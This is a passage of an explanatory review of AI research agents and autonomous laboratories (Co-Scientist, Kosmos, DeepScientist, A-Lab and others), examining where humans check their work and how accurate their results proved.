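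Researchers at Stanford University tested three of 15 hypotheses for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Each hypothesis involved a drug target among the proteins that control which genes a cell uses. The group tested drugs against these targets on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. One of the drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators have approved for cancer. Exposure to TGFβ, a signalling protein that promotes scarring, changes how cells package their DNA. Vorinostat reduced one set of these changes by 91%, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). This figure doesn't measure a reduction in liver disease.

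In the antimicrobial resistance study, scientists did not choose which hypotheses to test in the lab, because researchers at Imperial College London had already done the experiments. The researchers wanted to know how the same stretches of DNA, which spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses, reach many different species. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA picks up tails from several kinds of virus, and that these tails can attach to different bacteria. The Imperial group had reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it.

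This was a good test of the ranking because the researchers could compare the top answer with an experimental result that the system couldn't look up. But before the run began, they had picked a question that they knew had an answer, and they knew which background material was relevant. A scientist with an open question wouldn't know either of these things, and would have no existing experimental result to check the top-ranked idea against.

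In the two drug studies, selection was the last point at which people could stop a bad idea before it used up cells, reagents and staff time. Until then, a wrong hypothesis had used only some computing power and reading time. The experts could read the reasoning behind each proposal before deciding, and the public version of the tool links to the papers behind its claims.

Expert review before an experiment can miss a basic problem. In a separate Google project with the chemistry company Molecule.one, chemists adjusted a plan for 384 automated reactions. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, neither the chemists nor the AI noticed that two ingredients in nearly all the reactions were incompatible. A small trial batch might have exposed the fault at much lower cost.

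### Were the validated hypotheses new?

In the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues rate the novelty of the KIRA6 proposal as only "moderate". Outside critics were more critical of the novelty of the other two studies.

In March 2025, Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that the background material for the antimicrobial resistance study included a 2023 paper by the Imperial group that described how these stretches of DNA take tails from viruses. The group thought at the time that the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but later found that it could also use tails from outside the cell. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, accepted that all the pieces were already in print and said the system's contribution was to put them together.

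His answer seems fair, but it narrows the claim. Connecting published facts that specialists hadn't connected is useful, and they may have missed the connection because they believed in a limit that didn't exist. But the run started from a small, well-chosen set of papers, so it doesn't show that the agents would have found the right facts by themselves in the whole literature.

Le Page also quoted Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who said the liver drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. Gary Peltz, who led the Stanford work, pointed out that two of the three drugs from Co-Scientist showed promise in the organoids, while neither of the two he had picked himself did, even though his had more published evidence supporting them.

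Peltz's reply addresses whether the system chooses well, not whether its choices are new. The comparison is also very small, with only five drugs. If two of them were going to work regardless of who chose them, both would be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time. The result is a reason to run a larger trial in which experts and the system each nominate, say, 30 drugs, and a laboratory tests them all without knowing who proposed which.

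Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) criticizes the later *Nature* paper more mildly, calling its hypotheses mostly straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Such claims suit a brief expert check because a specialist can quickly judge whether the drug is plausible and the test affordable. A hypothesis that drew on several unfamiliar fields would take longer to assess and might need more than one reader.

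### What changed between the preprint and the *Nature* paper?

The *Nature* paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, keeps the three biomedical studies and the basic division of work, and adds to the leukaemia results. The preprint's main text reports drugs tested singly, while Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists single drugs and combinations among the published findings. Combinations make human selection more important because their number grows quickly. Thirty drugs can be paired in 435 ways, before anyone has chosen the doses.

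Google DeepMind describes the supervisor in the newer version as an adaptive planner that breaks a goal into steps and explores several avenues at once. The system can consult databases of drugs and proteins, and in some collaborations the company is testing it with AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. These additions give the agents more ways to check an idea before a scientist sees it, but they don't add a point at which a scientist has to approve the idea.

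The publicity around the *Nature* paper put more emphasis on human control. Nature Asia reports the team's position that a scientist "would always be in the loop", and Ars Technica describes researchers regularly applying their judgement to direct the system. That is a sensible way to use it, but in the published workflow it depends on the researcher's habits, since the agents don't have to wait. Human involvement was guaranteed because Co-Scientist couldn't do experiments itself.

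According to Clinical Laboratory International, the paper also lists stronger links to automated laboratories, better access to negative results and better fact-checking as priorities. Negative results matter at the check-in before laboratory work, when an expert reads the agents' report. If a failed drug test was never published, neither the agents nor the expert can take it into account, and the laboratory may repeat it.

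### Which loops did the August 2026 extension close?

Three months later, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, extended Co-Scientist from hypotheses to experiments and finished papers. They applied it in three fields and gave people a different amount of control in each. TechFeed describes the materials science work as led by humans, the biology as collaborative and the computer science as fully autonomous.

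In materials science, the team connected the system to a semi-automated reactor for chemical vapour deposition, a process in which hot gases react and leave a thin solid layer on a surface. The team wanted a safer way to make MXenes, very thin materials usually made with hazardous etching. Co-Scientist proposed a recipe, people and the reactor carried it out, and the outcome informed the next proposal. This cycle went through 25 rounds of human feedback and produced a layered material that resembles the intended MXene, but further experiments have to confirm its atomic structure.

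Those 25 rounds are the closest human supervision among the published uses of Co-Scientist described here. They also make it hard to tell how much of the recipe came from the system, because rounds differ in how much the chemist contributes. Suggesting a different starting compound contributes much more to the science than reporting that the furnace ran too hot. A useful log would separate these two kinds of round, as Fei and colleagues' log does.

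A second materials project made single-layer films of three semiconductors, each on the first attempt. A Gemini model called Deep Think adapted the recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, a task that had taken people days. It also controlled some of the instruments directly, but people still loaded the samples by hand. According to TechFeed, the crystals from the fast method were smaller and less even than those from an optimised recipe, and Samuel Schmidgall, the lead author, said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

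Loading a sample is a convenient time for a check, even though it requires no scientific judgment. If software can write a new recipe every few minutes but a technician has to load every sample, the technician sets the pace of the experiments. The laboratory could ask her to compare the temperature and gases with a safe range before she starts the furnace. A robotic loader would remove that opportunity unless someone added an approval step.

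In the biology project, researchers asked Co-Scientist to predict how colonies of engineered *E. coli* would spread as the dose of a chemical switch changed. The system worked from a small number of images. As in the antimicrobial resistance study, its predictions could be checked against experimental results, and they matched laboratory measurements that the researchers had not published. The agents ran the loop of prediction and comparison, while the physical evidence came from wet-lab experiments.

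In computer science, the agents could do the experiments themselves because these consisted of running code. They found a new way to organise the extra computation a language model uses to answer a question. This method outperformed six leading models on two demanding versions of HealthBench, a test of responses to medical questions. After the search, physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and judged that the new method reduced potential harm to patients.

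This autonomous project seems to conflict with the assurance in May that a scientist would always be in the loop. The two statements can both be true if "in the loop" includes choosing the question beforehand and judging the answer afterwards, but under that definition the entire search could run unsupervised.

### What did 30 experts find in the generated papers?

The extension also writes complete papers, and its developers added "reliability modules" meant to catch problems in them. Schmidgall and colleagues tested the modules in a double-blind study in which 30 domain experts wrote 450 reviews. The modules reduced plagiarism and hallucination (claims or references that a model has invented) and made the research safer.

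This human evaluation is much larger than Sakana AI's, which consisted of three papers sent to a workshop. Blinding also matters, because a reviewer who knows a paper went through extra checks may look less hard for faults. The result supports running such checks on every draft before an expert spends time on it.

The study compares kinds of software checking, and humans reviewed the papers only after they were complete. It doesn't test whether a scientist who looked at the experiments halfway through would have improved them further. A cleaner manuscript also doesn't guarantee sound experiments. A reference check could have caught the wrong citation in Sakana's accepted paper, but not the overlap between its training and test data.

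## How long do computational research agents work without a person?

Sakana's AI Scientist can work alone for about 15 hours, and Co-Scientist spent two days on its antimicrobial resistance hypotheses. Run times in four other projects range from half a day to twelve weeks. All of this research takes place entirely on computers, so no technician has to load samples, and a run can continue until its budget runs out or someone interrupts it.

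A stated run length is either how long the software ran or how long its developers allowed it to run. The quality of the work after that many hours has to be measured separately.

### Kosmos and its shared record

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses existing data. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the software then runs for up to 12 hours and returns three or four scientific reports. In an average run it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

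Runs of this length are hard for language models because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. As results pile up, the early ones no longer fit, and the work loses coherence. Kosmos handles this with a "structured world model", a record of findings that all its agents share.

The software works in cycles. It starts each cycle by assigning up to ten tasks to data analysis agents, which write and run code, and literature agents, which find and read papers. The tasks run in parallel, and the software adds a summary of each result to the shared record, which it then uses to propose tasks for the next cycle. An agent in cycle 15 can therefore build on a result from cycle 2 without rereading everything in between. The cycles end when the software classifies the objective as complete.

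The developers tested runs of up to 20 cycles, or roughly 200 tasks. If such a run takes the full 12 hours, a cycle lasts 36 minutes on average. The plant scientist's system ran only 40 experiments in the same time.

The shared record can also spread a mistake. If a summary in cycle 2 misstates a result, the software may propose later tasks based on that error. An obvious check-in would be to have a person read the record after the first few cycles, but the workflow Mitchener and colleagues describe has no approval point between the objective and the reports.

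### How accurate are the reports?

To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three representative reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one "Supported" or "Refuted". Without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, the experts had to reproduce each result with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. This is a demanding test because a fresh analysis would probably avoid the errors that rerunning faulty code would repeat.

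| Type of statement | Share accurate | Statements | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 55 | 8 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 28 | 5 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 19 | 8 |
| All | 79.4% | 102 | 21 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. A synthesis statement interprets data and literature together, for example by proposing a mechanism to explain a pattern. These statements make up 19% of the sample but 38% of the errors, so a scientist with little time should check them first. Because the sample has only 19 of them, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. But 84% of the other 83 statements were accurate, and chance alone is unlikely to explain why synthesis statements did so much worse.

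In one of the paper's seven case studies, the interpretation went beyond the data. Scientists had activated nerve cells that lower body temperature in mice, and the cooling protected the animals' brains from injury. Kosmos had to search the experiment's data for chemical changes that might explain the protection. It singled out the chemistry of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the scientists had in an analysis they hadn't yet published. Nine of its top fifteen chemicals also appeared in theirs.

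Kosmos then concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data can't settle this, because they record how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the cells were producing it. Someone who knew the measurement could have explained that in a sentence before or during the run.

### Does a longer Kosmos run stay useful?

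Academic groups working with the developers judged the findings at cycles 5, 10 and 20. They reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles. They also estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. The developers' own estimate is 4.1 months, based on 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis.

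The groups' time estimates only doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, so by that measure the run had produced about half its value after a quarter of its cycles. A person who read the findings at cycle 5, about three hours into a 12-hour run, would already have plenty to judge and could still redirect the remaining 15 cycles.

These ratings, from seven collaborations, measure usefulness rather than accuracy. The accuracy figures come from finished reports, so they don't show whether statements from late cycles are less reliable than those from early ones. That comparison would help most in choosing a run length, but it would require experts to audit the record at several points in the same run.

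Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a paper or a code notebook, which should make the report easier to audit. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested how well AI auditors could use such records. DiscoveryAgent's developers took 50 claims each from their own system, Kosmos and a simple coding agent, and gave the same auditing software access to each system's records. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of the other two systems. Kosmos's records consisted of 50 separate bundles of notebooks, memory transcripts and other files.

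This test is weak evidence about how well a human reader would do, because the developers of a rival system ran it and software did the auditing. It also measures how well the auditors did, not how many of Kosmos's claims were true. Still, a citation to a notebook saves a reviewer time only if she can quickly find what she needs there.

### A month of DeepScientist

DeepScientist, which Weng and colleagues released in 2025, ran for much longer. Its conference abstract describes "fully autonomous" discovery over month-long timelines. The campaign used more than 20,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

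The system treats research as Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which expensive tests to run. The method estimates each untested idea's likely gain and the uncertainty of that estimate. A common rule ranks ideas by their expected gain plus some fraction of the uncertainty. Suppose idea A has an expected gain of 3 points with an uncertainty of 1, and idea B has an expected gain of 2 with an uncertainty of 4. If the rule adds half the uncertainty, A scores 3.5 and B scores 4, so the riskier idea is tested first. A cumulative "Findings Memory" stores what the system has learned, like the shared record in Kosmos.

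DeepScientist generated about 5,000 ideas and "experimentally validated" about 1,100 of them, according to its paper's abstract. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes another system, puts the number of DeepScientist's genuine innovations at 21. The two figures are consistent if "validated" means tested. On that reading, DeepScientist tested 22% of its ideas, and about 2% of those tested led to genuine innovations. It used about 18 GPU hours per tested idea and about 950 per innovation.

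According to the abstract, people defined the challenges, but it doesn't describe what human supervisors did during the campaign or how often they checked on it. A month is therefore the longest the system could have run unsupervised, and the real figure could be a day. If the whole campaign fitted into 30 days, the system tested about 37 ideas a day, nearly as many as the plant scientist's full night of experiments. A supervisor who checked once a week would find more than 250 new results each time.

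She could shorten the list by checking only the ideas that appear to beat the existing method. That would catch false successes, but it would not catch good ideas that failed because of coding errors, and nobody is likely to search more than a thousand failures for those.

The team behind Jr. AI Scientist, which tries to improve on an existing paper, chose a smaller scale, generating about ten ideas and aiming to find one that worked. People filtered out some of the ideas, and others failed to outperform the method in the starting paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* notes that many university laboratories can't afford to test thousands of ideas, and suggests several ways to discard weak ones sooner, including human feedback.

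Human screening would save computing time, but it can also discard the rare success. Discarding half of DeepScientist's 1,100 candidates at random would save about 10,000 GPU hours and lose about ten of the 21 innovations. Screening is therefore worthwhile only if the person chooses better than chance.

### How a mathematician steers work in progress

Mathematicians often revise the question while they work on it, so a long run with fixed goals would suit them badly. Google's AI co-mathematician lets the user intervene while the agents continue in the background. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with a variant of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can slide around both left-hand and right-hand right-angled corners in a corridor, instead of just one corner.

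Any shape that fits gives a lower bound on the largest possible area. The mathematician in the example wants an upper bound, a proof that no shape above a certain size can fit. She uploads a recent paper and describes her aim to an agent called the project coordinator, which asks which variants she wants to study and what kind of bound would satisfy her. It then drafts a research question and a set of goals. She asks for changes to the wording, and the research begins only after she formally approves the result.

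The project coordinator assigns each goal to a separate workstream with its own coordinating agent. The first workstream searches the literature. The second develops a method for computing the bound, has a language model prove that the method is rigorous, and writes the code. A third then runs the search on many cloud machines in parallel.

The user can read interim reports from each workstream and send instructions through the project coordinator at any time. She can add a line of research, lift a restriction or view any agent's activity in detail. If the agents get stuck, the project coordinator describes the obstacle and asks her for help. The system also records failed attempts so that she and the agents can plan around them.

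The main output is a working paper with margin notes that show where claims came from and mark passages on which the AI reviewers have stalled. The notes help a busy reader decide where to look. As with other triggers that depend on uncertainty, an error that every AI reviewer accepts will get no note.

Once the user approves the goals, the co-mathematician's agents don't have to wait for her, so how long they work unsupervised depends on how often she checks in. The same is true of Co-Scientist, but the co-mathematician requires one approval and asks for help when it stops making progress.

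In the sofa example, a second approval point would fit naturally just before the large search. The search can establish an upper bound only if the proof behind its method is sound, and no proof-checking program has verified the system's informal proofs. If that proof has a gap, the computation on the cloud machines may establish nothing. Having a person read the proof first would take little effort, but the project coordinator starts the search as soon as the second workstream finishes successfully.

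Zheng and colleagues say that early users solved open problems with the system, identified new research directions and found references they had overlooked. These accounts are encouraging, but readers can't tell from them how much the system contributed and how much the mathematician did. The paper's headline result is a score of 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, the highest of any AI system evaluated at the time. Zheng and colleagues present it as a baseline for the system's underlying ability. The benchmark's questions are fixed in advance, so the score is little evidence of how well a project would go when its goals change over several days.

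### 936 agents over twelve weeks

The last project, Agent AlphaXiv, involved 35 laboratories and ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints (papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed). The organisers released their report as a preprint on 19 November. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) gives the report's title in Vietnamese, which translates as "A community of AI scientists".

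People chose the AI models, broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, analysed the results and wrote the papers. All the research was computational, on topics such as how to train language models further after their initial training. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created, where they criticised each other's plans and shared code.

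Times Higher Education reports that each of the 936 agents typically led a single study from the literature review to publication. The twelve weeks therefore cover the whole experiment, and one agent's run could have been far shorter. The laboratories together averaged 78 papers a week. How much humans intervened is also uncertain, because the laboratories reported their own interventions and, according to Báo Mới, nobody has fully verified those reports.

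### Did the agents' papers match human ones?

The organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people, without telling the judges who had written which. The two judges were themselves AI models. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives their average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
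|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The novelty gap looks small on this scale but much larger on a more concrete measure. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small, freely available models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

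The organisers conclude that original questions still depend on human researchers. The agents' habit of studying small models and familiar benchmarks fits that conclusion, but their budgets may also have contributed, since these are the cheapest things to study. A trial that gave some agents more money and others a more specific question would help separate the two explanations.

The agents' lead in rigour is less secure than the table suggests. Times Higher Education calls the ratings text-based, and a paper can describe a careful experiment that its code doesn't carry out. In the same study, agents reviewing each other's papers from the manuscripts alone overlooked errors in the experimental code. AI judges may also favour the way AI models write. The scores are therefore decent evidence that the agents' papers are clear and modest in their claims, but weaker evidence that the experiments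 were sound.

### What did running the code reveal?

Agents often corrected themselves in public. In some of the communities they formed, agents commonly withdrew mistaken claims before publication and reported negative results as often as positive ones. One agent retracted its main result as soon as it found the mistake, explaining that the correction shouldn't wait until the end of the study. A retraction like that would be a good trigger for a pause, because a supervisor could see exactly which conclusion had changed.

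Self-correction can fix only the mistakes that agents notice. In the final week, one laboratory set up the *Journal of Agent Research*, with AI agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers read the code attached to each paper and reran experiments on the original data. According to the study, these checks caught flaws that AI review of the text alone had missed.

Báo Mới reports that testing important criticisms by running the code and checking the data changed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The wording leaves it unclear whether the paper's conclusion or the critic's was overturned, so about half of either the seriously criticised papers or the serious criticisms were wrong. Either way, reading the text gave the right answer only about half the time in these disputes. The rate doesn't apply to all 936 papers, because the cases began with an important criticism.

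Rerunning code exposes numbers that don't match the paper and experiments that never ran, but it also repeats any fault in the code. Sakana's accepted paper would probably have passed a simple rerun, because the program would have mixed training and test examples again and produced similar scores. Finding that fault takes a specific test for duplicates, or an independent analysis like the one Kosmos's evaluators had to do.

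iXBT reports that after the twelve weeks, people had to go through the papers and decide which results deserved attention. Reviewing 936 papers is a large job, even if software has already rerun every experiment.

### Stated lengths and tested lengths

The table separates how long each project could run or did run from the work on which somebody measured its quality.

| Project | What people set | Stated length | Work done | When people return | What the quality measure covers |
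|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Objective and dataset | Up to 12 hours per run | About 200 tasks in 20 cycles | After the run, to read the reports | Accuracy: 102 statements from three finished reports. Usefulness: findings at cycles 5, 10 and 20 |
| DeepScientist | The research challenge | Month-long campaign | About 5,000 ideas, 1,100 of them tested | The abstract gives no schedule | Innovations from the whole campaign: 21 |
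| AI co-mathematician | Research question and goals, with formal approval | Open-ended | Several workstreams in parallel | Whenever the user chooses, or when the agents ask for help | Fixed benchmark problems, plus users' accounts of their projects |
| Agent AlphaXiv | Models, themes and budgets | 12 weeks for the whole experiment | 936 studies | During the work, by the laboratories' own account, and afterwards to sort the papers | 202 finished papers, which AI judges rated from the text |

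## When do people enter laboratories run by AI and robots?

A computational agent can work until its budget runs out, but a laboratory also needs someone to go in and restock clean sample holders, powder and growth medium. These visits should be counted separately from check-ins that require scientific judgement.

How often people enter a laboratory can differ greatly from how often they instruct its software. At A-Lab, a materials laboratory in California, people cleaned and refilled equipment while software chose and interpreted 353 experiments. At an X-ray instrument in New York State, a scientist wrote to the AI agents every few minutes.

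### How A-Lab makes and identifies a powder

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes and bakes ingredients to make inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day campaign to make 57 target compounds. A dispute over the results led to a correction, and the figures below come from the corrected text unless stated otherwise.

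People drew up the target list, starting with compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that were missing from a database of experimental structures. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and anything likely to react with air. That left 146 candidates, from which they chose 57 with readily available ingredients.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model predicts the baking temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, then load them into one of four furnaces, up to eight samples at a time. After baking, they grind the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.

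A crystal's repeating pattern of atoms scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so the scan shows peaks whose positions and heights depend on the structure. A neural network estimates from these peaks which compounds are present and in what amounts. Another program checks this estimate by Rietveld refinement. It calculates the peaks that the proposed mixture should produce, then adjusts details such as the spacing between atoms to match the measured pattern as closely as possible.

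If the target makes up more than half of the powder, the software records a success and stops working on that target. Otherwise an algorithm searches for a better recipe. The lab bakes the same ingredients at a temperature 300 °C lower to see which intermediate compounds form, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C. The algorithm uses the results to choose ingredients that avoid unhelpful intermediates. This search produced six targets that the literature-based recipes had failed to make at all.

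Every step after the scan depends on the identification. If the laboratory mistakes a failure for a success, it stops searching for that target. A misread scan can also add a false entry to the laboratory's record of observed reactions, which the algorithm uses to decide which experiments to skip.

### Who came in during the 17 days?

Before the campaign, people loaded vials, crucibles, mixing balls and bottles of powder. While it ran, someone had to refill powders and clean the sample holders by hand whenever the stock of holders ran out. People could repair one station while the others kept working. The laboratory's fault rate averaged about 3.9% over a year and a half. If that means 3.9 faults per 100 experiments, the campaign would have had about 14 faults, or nearly one a day.

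People exercised scientific judgement mostly before the experiments, when they chose the targets, and afterwards, when they repeated the refinements by hand to check the claimed successes. Szymanski and colleagues say this second analysis played no part in the laboratory's decisions. Their methods also call for manual analysis when an automated fit is poor, which could have triggered a pause. But the published workflow doesn't make the robots wait for that analysis, and the software's own results determined the next recipe.

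By that account, people may have visited the laboratory almost every day for 17 days, with no point at which a person had to approve its scientific decisions. The laboratory ran 353 experiments in that time, about 21 a day.

### What did the critics find?

The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Soon after it appeared in November 2023, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that the campaign discovered no new materials.

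The critics classified the errors in 36 samples that the original paper listed as full successes, including two that people had finished by hand, and found at least one error in 35. The last column of the table is an inference about when an expert could first have noticed each kind of error.

| Error | Samples, out of 36 | Earliest chance to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is very poor and often misses strong peaks | 18 | When the first scan and fit are ready |
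| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 | When someone compares the fit with the target |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing shows that the sample is ordered | 24 | When people approve the target list |
| The compound itself is already in the database | 3 | When people approve the target list, if they search the latest records |

The most common error is missing disorder, which occurs in many real crystals when two similar metals share the same positions at random. The predicted compounds give each element its own positions because disorder is hard to include in the calculations. A database of predictions may therefore list an ordered compound when the laboratory process produces a disordered one. Making the disordered version isn't a discovery if chemists already know it.

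The scan can sometimes show whether the metals in a compound are ordered or mixed. In a compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, one peak should be 59% as high as the tallest peak if the magnesium and nickel are ordered, but only 33% if they are mixed. A-Lab's fitted model greatly overestimated that peak's height, which is evidence against the predicted order.

In other cases the scan is little help. A predicted ordered compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen should give almost exactly the same pattern as a known disordered one. Even a perfect reading of the peaks could not show that A-Lab had made the ordered version, so the claim needed another kind of measurement.

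For their critique, Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the scans by digitising the published graphs, which made the data less precise, and they don't claim that their alternative fits are definitive. The lost precision matters most when different mixtures fit almost equally well. It matters less for strong peaks that the original fits plainly missed, and not at all for whether an earlier paper had already reported a compound.

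### What did the reply and the correction concede?

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 and posted additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve on its own.

That is a reasonable defence of the experiment's design, but it doesn't show whether the compounds were new. Someone still needs to check the unaided analysis independently before listing the compounds as discoveries.

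Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally more than two years after publication, in *Author Correction* (2026). They said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and reworded the paper accordingly. After dropping one compound that the training data included by mistake, they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed that work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and found the other four inconclusive.

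The success rate therefore fell from 41 of 58 targets, or 71%, to 36 of 57, or 63%. (These 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36 samples. The critics' set left out partial successes and included the two that people had finished by hand.)

One group confirmed 36 of 40 results, while another found errors in 35 of 36. Much of the gap comes from what each group counted. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered version or a partly disordered one. The critics asked whether the evidence showed a previously unknown, ordered compound, so a sample can pass the paper's test and still fail theirs.

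The two groups still disagree about the quality of many fits. But the correction removes the claim that matters most for a discovery, that the compounds were new to science. There is good evidence that the laboratory can make many compounds from a list, but poor evidence that its software can identify which of them are discoveries.

### When would an expert have seen the problem?

In the critics' error table, no sample has both of the last two errors, so 27 of the 36 matched something already known, in either ordered or disordered form. As a rough estimate, a solid-state chemist could have flagged up to 27 samples from the target list alone, before the robots baked anything, by asking whether anyone had made each compound with its metals mixed. The real number might have been a little lower, because three of the compounds entered the literature after the database snapshot used for the predictions.

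People checked the target list at the right time, comparing the candidates with a collection of recipes extracted from published papers and with a handbook of inorganic substances. But they were testing whether a compound was new to the software, which is little evidence that it is new to chemistry. The check was therefore too narrow to support the claim that followed.

Eight more samples had problems only with their fits, which nobody could have seen before the first scans. An expert could have started reading the scans on the first or second day, and a fit that misses a strong peak doesn't take long to reject. The software reported 41 targets in 17 days, so checking only its claimed successes would have meant reading two or three patterns a day.

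A daily reading can miss identical patterns across samples, though. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the patterns from supposedly different products were identical. This is easiest to notice with a week's results side by side, so a daily look at single fits and a weekly comparison across samples would catch different faults.

For compounds like the one containing tin and antimony, software could have flagged the problem before the run by simulating the target's diffraction pattern and comparing it with those of known related compounds. If the patterns are nearly the same, the laboratory's diffractometer won't be able to tell the compounds apart. A person can then drop the target or arrange a second test.

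### How did people narrow down the yeast hypotheses?

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, people using a system for studying brewer's yeast made their main scientific choice after the software had proposed its hypotheses. The paper on the system appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. Its senior author, Ross King, also built Adam, an early robotic laboratory.

The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how researchers assembled about 60,000 structured facts about yeast. A program searched these facts for logical rules and combined the rules with measurements of the chemicals in cells, producing 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A language model then helped design the experiments and translated the plans into instructions for laboratory machines.

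The researchers pursued hypotheses about five of the 16 amino acids: glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine. If the 1,933 candidates were spread evenly across the 16, this choice alone excluded about 1,300. As with Co-Scientist's drug list, the results can't be used to calculate a success rate for the full set.

Robots transferred liquids, grew the yeast and took samples. People provided the physical service, carrying sample plates between workstations and replacing supplies.

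The system predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment didn't support the predicted mechanism. Researchers then fed the new measurements back into the software, a human step that is harder to classify. The software ranked other chemicals that might explain resistance and identified aminoadipate as a candidate. In a new experiment, yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each additional millimole per litre of aminoadipate.

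If the researchers routinely passed on every result, this step was only a data transfer. If they chose this failure because it looked promising, the step was a scientific redirection, and an important one because it led to the study's main finding. A log would need to record why they passed on the result, as well as the transfer itself.

The system also avoided one laboratory run without a new human decision. It proposed that proline might help yeast resist formic acid, but its database already held relevant measurements from an earlier experiment that used proline as a control. Those measurements contradicted the idea, so the software gave it a lower priority. A similar search for known disordered compounds would have been useful at A-Lab.

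### A scientist in constant contact

The most detailed record of human decisions in these laboratories comes from the X-ray study, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026). A single scientist directed a team of AI agents over three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours. The work took place at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory that produces intense X-ray beams.

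Most of the work was mapping a film of tiny rods. In some places the rods lie flat in layers, and in others they stand upright in a hexagonal arrangement. The scientist wanted to find these regions and their boundaries without measuring every point.

An agent called the Team Lead turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialists, which handled the instrument, the data analysis, the choice of measurements and the live plots. In each cycle, the instrument program moved the film and took an image, and the analysis program extracted numbers from it. A third program then updated a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every unmeasured point, and used it to choose the next position. The scientist didn't have to approve individual positions.

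But the scientist sent 820 of the 4,794 recorded messages, an average of about one every four minutes over 50 hours, and made 557 of the 1,633 recorded decisions (34%). The longest unsupervised stretch was probably much longer than four minutes, and the time stamps in the full record could show how long it was.

### What does the audit trace record?

An ordinary instrument log records that a motor moved or a setting changed, but not who suggested the change, who agreed to it or which result persuaded them. The beamline team kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. After the sessions, the team used software to reconstruct those details from the messages.

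Language models first label the purpose of each message without seeing who sent it. They then extract four kinds of event: ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. Next they link the events, for example by matching a decision to the idea it adopted, the code edit that carried it out and the result that followed. A link counts only if at least two of three model-based verifiers accept it.

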